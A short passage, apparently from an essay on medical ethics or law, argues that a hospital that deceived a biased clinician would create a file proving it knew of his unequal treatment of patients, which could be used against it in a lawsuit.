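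The hospital would also have collected evidence that one of its clinicians treats patients unequally. If a patient sued over something the adjusted scores don't affect, such as the clinician's refusal to believe her account of her pain, the file the hospital had used to justify deceiving him would show that it knew about his unequal treatment of patients.
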